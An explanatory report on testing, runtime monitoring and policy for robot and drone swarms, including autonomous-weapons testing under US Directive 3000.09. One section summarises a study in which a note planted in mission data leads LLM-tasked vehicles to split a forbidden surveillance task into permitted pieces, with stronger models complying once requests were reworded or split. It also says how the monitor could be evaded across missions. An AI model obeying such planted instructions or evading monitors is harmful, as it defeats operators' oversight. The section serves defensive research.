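In the last case, the team would have done better to ignore the simulator, even though its overall success rate is no further from the real rate than in the other cases.

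Badithela and colleagues tested the method on robot manipulation and needed 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials. They also found a case in which the gap was too large for simulation to help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to manipulation. Both estimate average performance, which is much easier than bounding rare failures. If a team runs 140 missions both in simulation and on hardware and sees no failures, the correction is zero, but the real failure probability could still be about 2%.

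The missions have to be a random sample, as they do for the bound 3/n. Choosing them because the simulator shows a near-collision would distort the correction.

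## Monitors and safety filters during operation

Trials and simulations cannot cover every situation a group will meet, so engineers also use runtime assurance. When a safety condition is about to fail, a monitor switches control to a simple fallback, such as braking. In the Simplex architecture, a well-known version, the main controller can be arbitrarily complex because the safety argument does not depend on it.

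The engineer instead has to prove that the fallback, starting from any state in which it might take over, keeps the machine safe, and that the monitor always switches to it while the machine is still in such a state. Suppose two drones fly towards each other at 10 metres per second each and must stay 2 metres apart. They brake at 5 metres per second squared, so each needs 10 metres to stop. If they compare positions every half second and a message takes another half second to arrive, they may get 20 metres closer before they react. An error of 1.5 metres in each drone's position adds another 3 metres. The monitor must therefore act while the drones are still 2 + 20 + 20 + 3 = 45 metres apart, and almost half of that distance comes from delay.

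### Eight drones outdoors

Phillips and colleagues tested such a monitor on cheap hardware in an outdoor drone trial. Each drone carried a Raspberry Pi (a small single-board computer) and a low-power radio. Every half second, it sent the others a time-stamped box showing its predicted region for the next four seconds, allowing for errors of 1.5 metres in position and 1.5 metres per second in velocity. It ignored any received box that had expired, and braked if an unexpired one overlapped with its own.

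With these errors, a drone flying at a steady 10 metres per second could be up to 47.5 metres ahead after four seconds (4 × 11.5 + 1.5). The box covers the whole four seconds at once, so two drones that would cross the same point three seconds apart would also trigger the brakes. Dividing the four seconds into shorter steps gives a tighter box but takes longer to calculate. In one example, boxes calculated in 1 millisecond overlapped, while boxes calculated in 50 milliseconds from the same starting states did not. The researchers chose a limit of 5 milliseconds, because by then any further improvement was smaller than the position error.

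To test the monitor, a ground station interrupted a tracking mission and sent all the drones to the same point at the same altitude, as a faulty swarm controller might. The monitor detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact, and the drones stopped in time. The paper also gives 140 as the total number of vehicle flights, and only six deployments involved all eight drones. If the 140 attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate for this kind of encounter would be about 2%. Based only on the six eight-drone deployments, all without a failure, the bound is 39%.

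The timing measurements are more informative than the clean record. The table gives the range of the eight drones' worst times in each of the two test phases.

| Task | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the box | 15–16 ms | 4.7–5.3 ms |
| Broadcasting it | 0.58–0.97 s | 1.9–2.8 s |
| Decoding a received box | 0.12–0.13 ms | 0.03–0.07 ms |
| Checking for overlap | 0.007–0.012 ms | 0.58–0.71 ms |

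In the first phase, the calculation took three times its 5-millisecond limit. The program started another refinement whenever any time remained, although each took about twice as long as the one before. For the second phase, the researchers made the program predict whether the next refinement would finish in time.

The radio was a bigger problem, because each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. Phillips and colleagues calculate that at least one of five consecutive messages arrives with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. This assumes that losses are independent, but interference in a crowded swarm can block several messages in a row.

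Their rule for fitting five messages into the warning time also seems to have a sign error. It adds the broadcast delay to the four-second horizon, but the delay uses up part of that horizon, so the interval between messages should be at most (4 − delay)/4 seconds. For a typical delay of half a second, the limit is 0.88 seconds, so the half-second interval is short enough. For the worst delay of 2.8 seconds, the limit is 0.3 seconds, so the half-second interval is too long, and even a 0.3-second interval would leave no time to brake.

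Phillips and colleagues estimate that the onboard computers could handle a swarm of 3,968 drones. With the slower overlap checks from the second phase, the same formula gives about 630. They stress that the radio network would fail well before the computing limit, though they did not measure the swarm size at which this would happen. Eight drones sent 16 messages a second and lost 40% of them, and at the same rate per drone, 630 would send 1,260. The team's simulator delivered messages under ideal conditions, so this part of the reality gap appeared only in the field. Few other teams could have found it, since hardly any of the papers in the team's survey reported outdoor flights with more than three drones.

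The guarantee also depends on the motion model, which projects the box from the drone's current motion. A drone that turns sharply after broadcasting may leave its box before it sends the next one.

### Barrier functions

The drones in this trial hovered after braking until the ground station sent an all-clear. A gentler kind of filter changes each robot's command only as much as safety requires. Many such filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter enforces

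dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. At h = 0 it must not fall at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, apply this to robots whose velocities the controller can set directly. For robots i and j at positions pᵢ and pⱼ, with velocities uᵢ and uⱼ and a minimum distance D,

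hᵢⱼ = |pᵢ − pⱼ|² − D².

The rate of change of hᵢⱼ is 2(pᵢ − pⱼ)·(uᵢ − uⱼ), which depends on both robots' velocities. To decentralise the condition, each robot takes half the responsibility:

−(pᵢ − pⱼ)·uᵢ ≤ γhᵢⱼ/4 and (pᵢ − pⱼ)·uⱼ ≤ γhᵢⱼ/4.

Adding the two inequalities gives back the original condition. Each robot has one such inequality for every neighbour. It solves a standard optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the velocity closest to its main controller's command among those that satisfy all its inequalities.

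For two robots a distance d apart, the highest speed at which each may approach the other is γ(d² − D²)/(4d). With D = 2 metres and γ = 1 per second, this gives:

| Distance | h | Highest approach speed of each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 96 | 2.4 m/s |
| 5 m | 21 | 1.05 m/s |
| 3 m | 5 | 0.42 m/s |
| 2.1 m | 0.41 | 0.05 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 | 0 |

Robots cannot change speed instantly. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) therefore limits the speed at which two robots may approach each other to √(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(d − D)), where αᵢ and αⱼ are their maximum accelerations, d is the distance between them and D is the minimum safe distance. If a heavy robot can accelerate at 1 m/s² and a light one at 3 m/s², and they are 4 metres apart with D = 2 metres, they may approach each other at up to 4 metres per second. One of the paper's rules for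 sharing responsibility assigns a quarter of the constraint to the heavy robot and three quarters to the light one. Robots that do not know their neighbours' acceleration limits estimate them from observed motion.

Wang and colleagues prove that the swarm stays safe if every robot satisfies its share of every constraint. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, so the guarantee no longer holds if a neighbour ignores its share. In the table's example, a robot 3 metres from such a neighbour may still drive towards it at 0.42 metres per second.

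The robot must also have a command that satisfies all its constraints. Under the simpler velocity model, standing still always satisfies them if the robots start in a safe state. With limited acceleration, a robot between two fast-approaching neighbours may have to accelerate left to avoid one and right to avoid the other, leaving no command that satisfies both constraints. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, a 2026 paper, addresses this problem and the division of responsibility between robots.

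The theorem also assumes continuous control, whereas digital controllers update commands at intervals. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) states that its guarantee covers only the update instants. If updates are a tenth of a second apart, two robots that each move towards the other at 1 metre per second get 20 centimetres closer between updates.

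### Safe for ever, and stuck for ever

Suppose two robots approach each other head-on at 1 metre per second, each with a goal behind the other. With the same values of D and γ, the filter begins to slow them when they are about 4.8 metres apart. From then on, dh/dt = −h, so h shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵗ. Ten seconds later, their separation is less than a millimetre above the 2-metre limit and they have practically stopped, so they avoid a collision but never reach their goals.

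The robots could drive round each other, but neither controller produces a sideways command, because each robot's desired velocity and the filter's correction both point along the line between the robots. Grover and colleagues prove that robots in this arrangement always end in deadlock, even if one robot's main controller is much more aggressive than the other's. They prove the same for three identical robots that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and have to reach points directly across it.

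It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In an earlier paper, *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) show that the deadlock states of two robots have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible states. A small sideways push can therefore free the robots. In their experiments, two wheeled robots deadlocked only when perfectly aligned. This was so hard to arrange that the researchers started the robots in a deadlocked position. But the 2022 paper reports that three real robots did get stuck and needed manual intervention. In a narrow corridor, robots can block each other even without perfect alignment.

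Random pushes are not guaranteed to work, because the robots may get stuck again or come too close to each other. In the method of Grover and colleagues, when a robot has practically stopped but is still away from its goal, the two robots instead circle each other at exactly the minimum distance until they have swapped places, and then drive on. The researchers prove that both robots reach their goals, and say the proof extends easily to three robots. Four or more are harder because the number of possible deadlock patterns grows quickly. The researchers counted 4 patterns for three robots and 18 for four, and their lower bound of (N + 1)(N − 1)!/2 gives almost two million for ten.

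*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) tries to prevent deadlock at doorways and crossings by slightly changing the robots' motion before they meet. It calls doing this optimally, with minimal interference and no central control, an open problem. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) lets each robot turn deadlock resolution on or off based on an indicator.

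Rules for shared spaces also complicate the mathematics. Safety at a corridor may require that robot 1 or robot 2 is outside it, with enough room to brake. The natural barrier for this "or" is the larger of two functions, but *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) points out that this barrier has a kink where the two functions cross, so the standard method cannot use it directly. Some new filters still come without a proof that the robots will make progress. The capability-aware filter, for example, explicitly does not guarantee freedom from deadlock.

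### Monitoring the whole group from inside

Two drones can detect an approaching collision by comparing two boxes, but checking other collective properties requires information from many agents. For example, a drone that stops hearing from three others cannot tell whether they have crashed, formed a separate group, or lost some messages.

Runtime verification checks a system's behaviour against a formal specification while the system runs. According to *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications Semantics, Properties, Analysis, and Simulation* (2018), the main difficulties without a central observation point are that each monitor has only a partial view and that the monitors have to communicate and reach agreement.

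Differences between drones' clocks can make a monitor's report wrong even if every message arrives. Suppose at most three drones may be in a zone at once. Three are inside when drone 1 reports leaving at 12:00:01.2 and drone 4 reports entering at 12:00:01.4. If their clocks can differ by half a second, drone 4 could have entered first, so that four drones were briefly in the zone. A monitor that does not allow for clock error would report that the swarm obeyed the rule, even though it may have broken it.

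What monitors can achieve depends on assumptions about the network. In *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023), several monitors each see some of the events and exchange messages to evaluate a specification. The method assumes that monitors never fail, messages are never lost or altered, and clock differences stay within a known limit. *Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks* (Danielsson and Sánchez, 2023) allows messages to take arbitrarily long, but still assumes that none is lost or duplicated. Without a limit on delay, a monitor cannot guarantee a verdict by any deadline, so the method is better suited to checking completed deliveries than detecting imminent collisions. A radio network like the one in the drone trial can lose messages, which breaks the no-loss assumption unless drones resend each message until it gets through, turning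 losses into delays.

If messages can take arbitrarily long, a monitor cannot tell whether another monitor has crashed or is just slow. A classic theorem, cited in *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (2025), shows that under these conditions no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the processes agree on a decision if even one may crash. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers studied how many different verdicts, or "opinions", such monitors need. For some properties, monitors need more than "yes" and "no", because those with different partial views must give intermediate answers that can later be combined.

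Engineers usually work around the theorem with a timeout, which treats an agent as failed after a set period of silence. This adds the assumption that a healthy agent's messages always arrive within that period, which a slow but healthy drone may violate.

### Swarms tasked through language models

A group can also break a rule through a series of actions that are each allowed. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in reconnaissance swarms where a large language model on each vehicle turns written orders into tasks, while conventional controllers handle flying and collision avoidance. According to the paper, Simplex and similar designs protect a single vehicle but do not cover rules that apply to the whole mission.

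In the main scenario, three aircraft and one ground vehicle may not assemble a complete intelligence profile of a protected facility without approval. An adversary plants a note in the mission data telling them to divide the work. One vehicle records coordinates, another takes images, a third identifies communications equipment and the fourth maps access routes. Each of these tasks is permitted, and each vehicle transmits 300 bytes, below its own limit. Together they complete the profile without approval and exceed the swarm's 900-byte transmission budget. One vehicle also enters a restricted zone without authorisation.

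The framework has three tiers. A monitor on each vehicle checks that vehicle's limits, a squad coordinator combines reports from nearby vehicles, and a mission monitor checks rules for the whole swarm. Each verdict records whether the monitor found a violation and whether the evidence is complete. If evidence is missing, "no violation" becomes "unknown". Gaps in the report numbers show that reports are missing, and a clock that runs independently of the vehicles shows when one stops reporting.

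The researchers compared this with an ordinary central monitor on the mission's three violations:

| Fault | Ordinary central monitor | Three-tier framework |
|---|---|---|
| None | Detects 3 | Detects 3 |
| One image report lost | Detects 2, wrongly clears 1 | Detects 2, marks 1 unknown |
| One vehicle jammed | Detects 1, wrongly clears 2 | Detects 1, marks 2 unknown |

The monitors on individual vehicles detected none of the violations. The framework detects no more violations than the ordinary monitor, but it does not treat missing reports as evidence that nothing is wrong. A longer timeout reduces false reports of silent vehicles but delays the detection of jamming. With a two-second timeout, the clock wrongly reported a silent vehicle about 2.9 times per mission. A five-second timeout reduced this to 0.5. A ten-second timeout eliminated these false reports, but jamming then took about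 nine seconds to detect.

All the vehicles were simulated, and the main results come from a simple, repeatable mission generator. The team also ran the mission with four copters in a flight simulator and sent 1,000 events through real messaging software, where the typical delay was 3.7 milliseconds. Real language models produced the divided tasks. In a separate study of seven models, weaker ones followed the planted note. The strongest refused the open request but complied when the researchers reworded it or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Kekatos and colleagues describe their results as controlled tests of the design and do not claim to have measured accuracy in operation.

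The framework is also less decentralised than the swarm it monitors, because its top tier runs on one mission node, which the threat model assumes an attacker cannot compromise. The framework checks only the rules someone has written down, and an attacker can evade it by spreading the collection over several missions.

The paper sketches an argument that its verdicts are sound and leaves a full proof to future work. It claims that lost messages can hide a violation but never create a false one, because the properties it relies on stay violated when more events arrive. This holds for the transmission budget, since further transmissions only increase the total, but not for the other two rules as the paper defines them, because both make an exception for prior authorisation. If a vehicle enters the zone with permission but the message granting it is lost, the monitor reports a false violation.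 The faults in the table removed an image report or silenced a vehicle, so they did not test this case. A full proof would need a rule that also changes "violation" to "unknown" when an authorisation might be missing.

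## Testing of autonomous weapons and drone swarms

An armed swarm must meet the same requirements as any other group of machines and also use force only as its commander intended. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, on the need for confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Testers can check part of this one drone at a time, for example that no drone fires outside a permitted area. A limit on total strikes is a collective property, because whether one more strike is allowed depends on what the other drones have done.

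Suppose a commander authorises a swarm to destroy any three vehicles in a large enemy depot. Each drone strikes a vehicle as soon as it finds one, unless it has already received reports of three strikes. A report takes half a second to reach the other drones. If a fourth drone finds a vehicle less than half a second after the third strike, it has not yet received the third report, so it strikes too. The table assumes that each drone finds a different vehicle at a random moment during a ten-minute search, and that no reports get lost.

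| Drones in the group | Chance of more than three strikes |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8% |

The software is the same in every row, and every drone follows its rule. Tests with one or three drones would not reveal the fault.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive's testing rules cover both kinds.

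Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" of three things. The system has to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It has to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or ask an operator. It has to be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small. The programme must include verification and validation of hardware and software, developmental testing while engineers are still building the system, and operational testing in realistic use.

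The directive requires all of this to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", but it does not define emergent behaviour or prescribe a method for finding it. Testers cannot list unanticipated behaviours in a test plan, so they need methods that can find them, such as a directed search for failures or a model checker. A designer who foresees the problem of the late strike report can calculate its probability in a few lines, but otherwise finding it depends on somebody running the whole group, with realistic delays, often enough to see it happen.

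The directive itself sets no numerical limit on failures, so it gives no way to tell whether a 1.7% chance of an extra strike is acceptable. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, which seems to cover a fourth strike when the commander allowed three. Minimising failure means reducing such engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

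Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions off. In a swarm without a central controller, the switch-off command has to reach every drone. In the outdoor trial by Phillips and colleagues, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. If losses were independent, a single broadcast would reach all of 20 drones about once in 27,000 attempts. Ten broadcasts would reach all of them 99.8% of the time, but would take about five seconds at two a second. A drone that had flown out of range would still miss all ten.

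Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research and engineering chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. At the first review they check that plans for testing exist, and at the second they check that testing has assessed the system under realistic conditions.

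Some swarms could avoid this review, which does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking equipment rather than people. A swarm that shoots down drones approaching a base could therefore be exempt if an operator can stop it. A swarm might also be exempt if its operator selects a particular formation of tanks and leaves the drones to divide the tanks among themselves. The directive counts a particular formation as a "specific target group", so the operator has arguably selected the targets. However, how the drones divide the tanks is a collective behaviour, which could go wrong if several drones chose the same tank.

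Weapons exempt from senior review must still be tested. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver covers only the review requirements, so the testing section still applies.

### The weapon and the group

The directive regulates the "weapon system". Its glossary defines target groups, operators and operating states, but has no term for a group of weapons that act together. A programme office could submit a whole swarm as one weapon system, which would be sensible for the strike limit, or submit a single type of drone and treat the others as part of its surroundings. The testing rules would apply either way, but only submitting the whole swarm would clearly make the group's behaviour the subject of the tests.

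Groups that mix armed and unarmed drones are harder to classify because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, even autonomous ones. For example, unarmed scouts might look for vehicles and send the vehicles' positions to armed drones. If the two types belong to separate programmes, the scouts might fall outside the directive, although a false report from a scout could cause an unintended strike. Testing the armed drones with perfect reports would not reveal this risk, so the evidence has to cover the scouts' errors and the messages between the two types.

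The same difficulty arises when one software package directs many kinds of aircraft and boats. The software may have passed its tests with one set of vehicles and then be used with another that has different sensors, speeds and radios. Testing the vehicles and the software separately does not show how they will behave together, because no single vehicle contains the decisions that matter and the software alone has no braking distance or turning circle.

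One possible answer to Will Roper's question about who owns a swarm is a new headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star command, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The plan needs legislation, and officials intend to discuss buying powers with Congress. A command that bought several types of drone could commission trials of them together, but none of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing.

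### Retesting after a change

Under the Department of Defense's directive, any change made after a system has passed its first operational tests must be tested to make sure that it has not weakened critical safety features. The directive calls for automated tools, including simulation, wherever feasible. Testers must also identify any new operating states. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees how realistic such tests are, can order tests of each new or revised state. If a change affects how the system moves between states, the whole system may need further operational testing.

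What counts as a new state depends on whether the system is defined as one drone or the whole group. Suppose each drone has five modes: searching, tracking, striking, returning and out of contact. An update then adds a sixth mode, relaying messages for other drones.

| What the testers treat as a state | Before the update | After it | New states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mode of one drone | 5 | 6 | 1 |
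| How many of ten drones are in each mode | 1,001 | 3,003 | 2,002 |
| The mode of each of ten named drones | 9.8 million | 60.5 million | 50.7 million |

The first reading requires little testing but ignores interaction between drones. The third makes it impossible to test each new state separately. Counting the drones in each mode gives few enough states to simulate, although it leaves out where the drones are, and testers would still have to choose a small sample of states for live flights.

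An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the reviewers approved. The list does not include the number of units operating together. A commander who sends 100 drones instead of 20 may have changed none of the five, yet in the strike example the chance of exceeding the limit rises almost fivefold. Officials could treat a larger group as a new mission, and the separate duty to monitor changes in "system design" might also cover it, but neither is certain. An approval for a swarm should therefore state the largest group it covers.

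Frequent software updates make retesting harder still. In its testing guidance, the Pentagon expects some autonomous systems to receive updates weekly or even daily. A team needs about 300 missions without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% would fail. If the software changes every week and the count restarts with each version, the team has to run about 43 missions a day. At the same confidence level, one successful mission shows only that the success rate is above 5%, and ten without a failure show that it is above 74%. Teams that update this often have to rely largely on simulation, or on an argument that the change cannot affect the behaviour in question. Such an argument is harder to make for a group of drones, because a small change in one drone's timing can alter what all the others do.

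### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, his memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews. The deadline was therefore 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the version to use.

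The memorandum gives some idea of what the revision might contain. Mondaq reports that AI for national security must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that agencies must test it for security and reliability. AP quotes a requirement that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Neither account mentions a test for groups of weapons. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up adoption, which could leave less time for trials, but its wording on control would also support stricter tests of whether a commander can stop a swarm.

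Commentators differ on how much the revision might change. According to Mondaq, it could radically alter the American approach to warfare with AI. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions and calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. For swarms, a modest update could help considerably by defining when several weapons count as one system and adding group size to the list of changes that require a new review.

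The annual review could also affect long programmes. A swarm might receive approval for development under one version of the directive and need approval for fielding under another. Its developers would then need test records detailed enough to address requirements added after development began.

### Legal reviews and international commitments

The Department of Defense's directive requires a preliminary legal review before a weapon enters formal development and a full one before fielding. It also requires legal review of modifications. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions similarly requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol.

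Lawyers reviewing a weapon depend on engineers for much of the evidence. They may need to know how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, or how far its effects spread. Evidence about a single drone may not be enough to assess a swarm. Suppose each drone correctly calculates that its own strike on a bridge would cause little harm to people nearby. If five drones strike at once on that basis, the combined harm may be far greater than any of them allowed for. Reviewers would have to establish whether the drones take one another's strikes into account, and how quickly.

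The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a wider commitment. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), 58 countries have endorsed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Australia. Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, India and Pakistan have not. Under the declaration, states should test military AI rigorously within "well-defined uses" and throughout its life, and should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. A government could apply this to a swarm by specifying the swarm's size, mix of vehicles and radio conditions when defining its use.

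### Two meanings of "emergent" in the Pentagon's guidebook

The Department of Defense guidebook turns the directive's general requirements into practical advice for test teams, but it is not binding. It describes itself as a snapshot of a changing field and does not claim that its methods guarantee success. A future edition is to include case studies of land, sea, air, space and swarm autonomy.

The guidebook uses "emergent" in two senses. It applies the word to behaviour that autonomous systems may show in response to changing real-world conditions, and also to unpredictable behaviour that is a risk of "black box" components, whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Both kinds can occur in a single machine. The department gives the example of a car that stops whenever it sees a certain shade of red because its vision software never properly learned what a stop sign is.

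Elsewhere, the guidebook links emergent behaviour to interaction, which is close to the meaning that matters for swarms. It describes integration testing as "necessary but not sufficient" to show how components or systems will work together or to detect every emergent behaviour, and it asks testers to examine interactions at several levels. The directive requires analysis of emergent behaviour without specifying which of the two meanings applies. A contractor could therefore find and fix several odd responses in a single drone's vision software and report that it had done the analysis, without learning anything about the strike limit.

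The advice on requirements also focuses on the individual machine. Test teams should help write requirements from the start, so that each is complete, consistent and testable. A requirement for autonomy should state which decisions "the platform" must make, what it needs to know, how to judge a decision, and the conditions under which it will have to decide. In the strike example, no platform decides how many strikes the group makes, so someone has to write the group's limit as a separate requirement and then work out what each drone must do to satisfy it.

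Badly written requirements can also contradict each other. The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must not touch objects but must pick up a tool. A swarm ordered to "strike every vehicle found" and to "make no more than three strikes" has the same problem, unless the requirements state that the limit takes priority.

The Department of Defense recommends examining a system's decision-making by following the "OODA loop", in which an agent observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Testers should look for weaknesses at each stage, such as noisy sensors or poor choices under pressure. This works well for one drone, but in the strike example each drone's loop works correctly on its own. The fourth drone correctly counts the reports that have arrived, applies its rule and strikes. The fault lies in the half second between one drone's action and another's observation, so a group test has to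 follow information from drone to drone and time each step.

Human supervision would not help much here. The guidebook distinguishes between systems in which a person must approve each decision, systems in which a person watches and can intervene, and systems that run without oversight. It notes that in missile defence, a supervisor may have too little time to respond or may simply trust the machine. Half a second is also too short for someone to notice the third strike and stop the fourth. If a person had to approve each strike, the limit would hold as long as all requests went to that one person, but the swarm would then depend entirely on one central point.

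### Starting small

The guidebook's basic strategy is to test components first, then assemblies, whole vehicles, and finally teams of vehicles. At each level, testers run a large batch of cheap, approximate trials and use the results to choose a few expensive, realistic ones. If the results disagree, testers look for the faulty assumption in the cheap trials, correct it, and rerun them. They then widen the scope and start another cycle.

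This is an efficient way to use a limited budget, and it catches simple faults before they can endanger anyone. Its weakness for swarms is how testers choose the conditions for the next level. The Department of Defense advises them to drop conditions in which the system is known to fail or to succeed easily, because such trials add little evidence. In the strike example, trials of one drone would show that it counts reports perfectly in every condition. A test team might reasonably classify counting as an easy success and leave it out of later trials, which are the only ones that could expose the fault. The team would make the same mistake with the two robots in the narrow corridor.

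Test teams can avoid this by carrying forward two lists. The first covers conditions in which a single drone nearly fails, such as strong gusts. The second covers everything a drone does that depends on information from its neighbours, however well it performed alone. Strike reports, position messages and the division of targets would therefore stay in the programme until the team had tested them with a full-sized group.

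The guidebook recommends early trials with small, inexpensive vehicles but acknowledges that simplified equipment may miss interactions present in the complete system. Testing a swarm with only a few vehicles also simplifies the system. In the strike example, five drones exceed the limit about once in 240 missions, so a team that flew 50 missions with five drones would probably never see them exceed it.

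### Trillions of conditions

The Department of Defense estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios for an autonomous system could easily number in the billions to trillions. It lists ten weather factors, from temperature to sun angle, along with terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and teammates. Twenty such factors with four levels each give about 1.1 trillion combinations.

This estimate counts teammates as one more factor, alongside rain and vegetation. Testers can fix the rain in advance, at least in a simulator, but teammates and the system under test react to each other, so testers can choose where the teammates start but not what they do afterwards. Each of the trillion combinations can therefore lead to many different missions, depending on small differences in timing.

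Fast simulation can cover some of this. The guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and could examine "trillions of scenarios". That may be possible for a simple model of a single decision, but Yao and colleagues needed two minutes per swarm mission. At that rate, 1,000 machines would take about 3,800 years to run a trillion missions. According to the guidebook, some decision software also runs properly only at normal speed, so speeding up the simulation makes it less realistic.

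Testers therefore have to choose a small sample, and Pentagon regulations require them to use statistical methods to do so. One such method is the design of experiments, in which testers vary several factors at once and estimate the effect of each from the same set of missions. Suppose there are three factors with two levels each. A full test would need eight missions, but four can include every level twice:

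| Mission | Wind | Jamming | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong | None | 10 |
| 2 | Calm | Heavy | 10 |
| 3 | Calm | None | 50 |
| 4 | Strong | Heavy | 50 |

If each factor acts separately, four missions are enough to estimate all three effects. But if the swarm fails only when strong wind and heavy jamming coincide, whatever its size, then only mission 4 fails. That result could equally be caused by any two of the three factors combined, or by all three. If the swarm fails only in strong wind and heavy jamming with ten drones, none of the four missions reveals the problem.

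Designs like this need fewer missions because they assume that combinations of factors have little effect beyond that of each factor alone. That is risky for swarms, because their failures so often come from combinations. The Department of Defense also recommends sequential testing, which reduces the risk by building each round on the last. After mission 4 failed, the team could fly the four missing combinations to find the cause. If the first four missions had all succeeded, the team would have had no obvious reason to continue testing.

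The guidebook also suggests replacing a slow simulation with a surrogate, a simple formula fitted to the simulation's results. Engineers can build one for each component and link them together. A surrogate can predict thousands of cases in seconds, but it is least reliable outside the range of the data it was fitted to. For example, a formula fitted to groups of 5 to 20 drones might predict the behaviour of 100 quite well until the radio channel became overloaded and delays rose sharply. The department recommends checking surrogates for overfitting and sampling the simulation thoroughly. For a swarm, the samples should include groups as large as the largest one planned.

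### Simulation alongside live flights

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense considers simulation most effective as a complement to live testing and warns against treating it as a replacement. It lists the ability to model several autonomous systems at once, including "swarm dynamics", among simulation's strengths and the reality gap among its weaknesses. The Department also claims that simulation "ensures comprehensive testing" by addressing all operational conditions and edge cases. That claim is too strong, because no simulator can cover a trillion combinations or reproduce an effect that its designers left out.

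Message delay is one such effect. The next table repeats the strike example with three assumed delays in a report's arrival. The longest is the worst broadcast time that Phillips and colleagues measured with their eight drones.

| Delay | Chance of a fourth strike, 20 drones | Chance of a fourth strike, 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.7% | 8% |
| 2.8 seconds | 9% | 37% |

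A simulator that assumes messages arrive instantly would never show an extra strike, however many missions it ran. Live flights could reveal the error, but finding it by counting failures would probably take many missions. With 20 drones and a half-second message delay, ten live missions have only a 15% chance of including an extra strike. If the team instead recorded when each message was sent and received, it would detect the delay on the first flight. It could then add the measured delays to the simulator and run it again.

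To make such measurements, testers need access to the drones' internal records. The guidebook lists limited data on communications, states and decisions as one reason an evaluation can go wrong, and says that some companies are likely to withhold important data as proprietary. A tester with only flight tracks might see four strikes but be unable to tell whether a report had arrived late, a drone had miscounted, or an operator had authorised the fourth. Buyers therefore need to secure access to these records in the contract, before the first trial.

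More of the department's advice suits swarms well. Testers should run the drones' actual software in the simulator where practical, use government-owned simulators, and compare the spread of simulated and real results as well as their averages. The comparison by Ligot and Birattari suggests that government ownership helps only if the developer has not tuned the drones on the same model.

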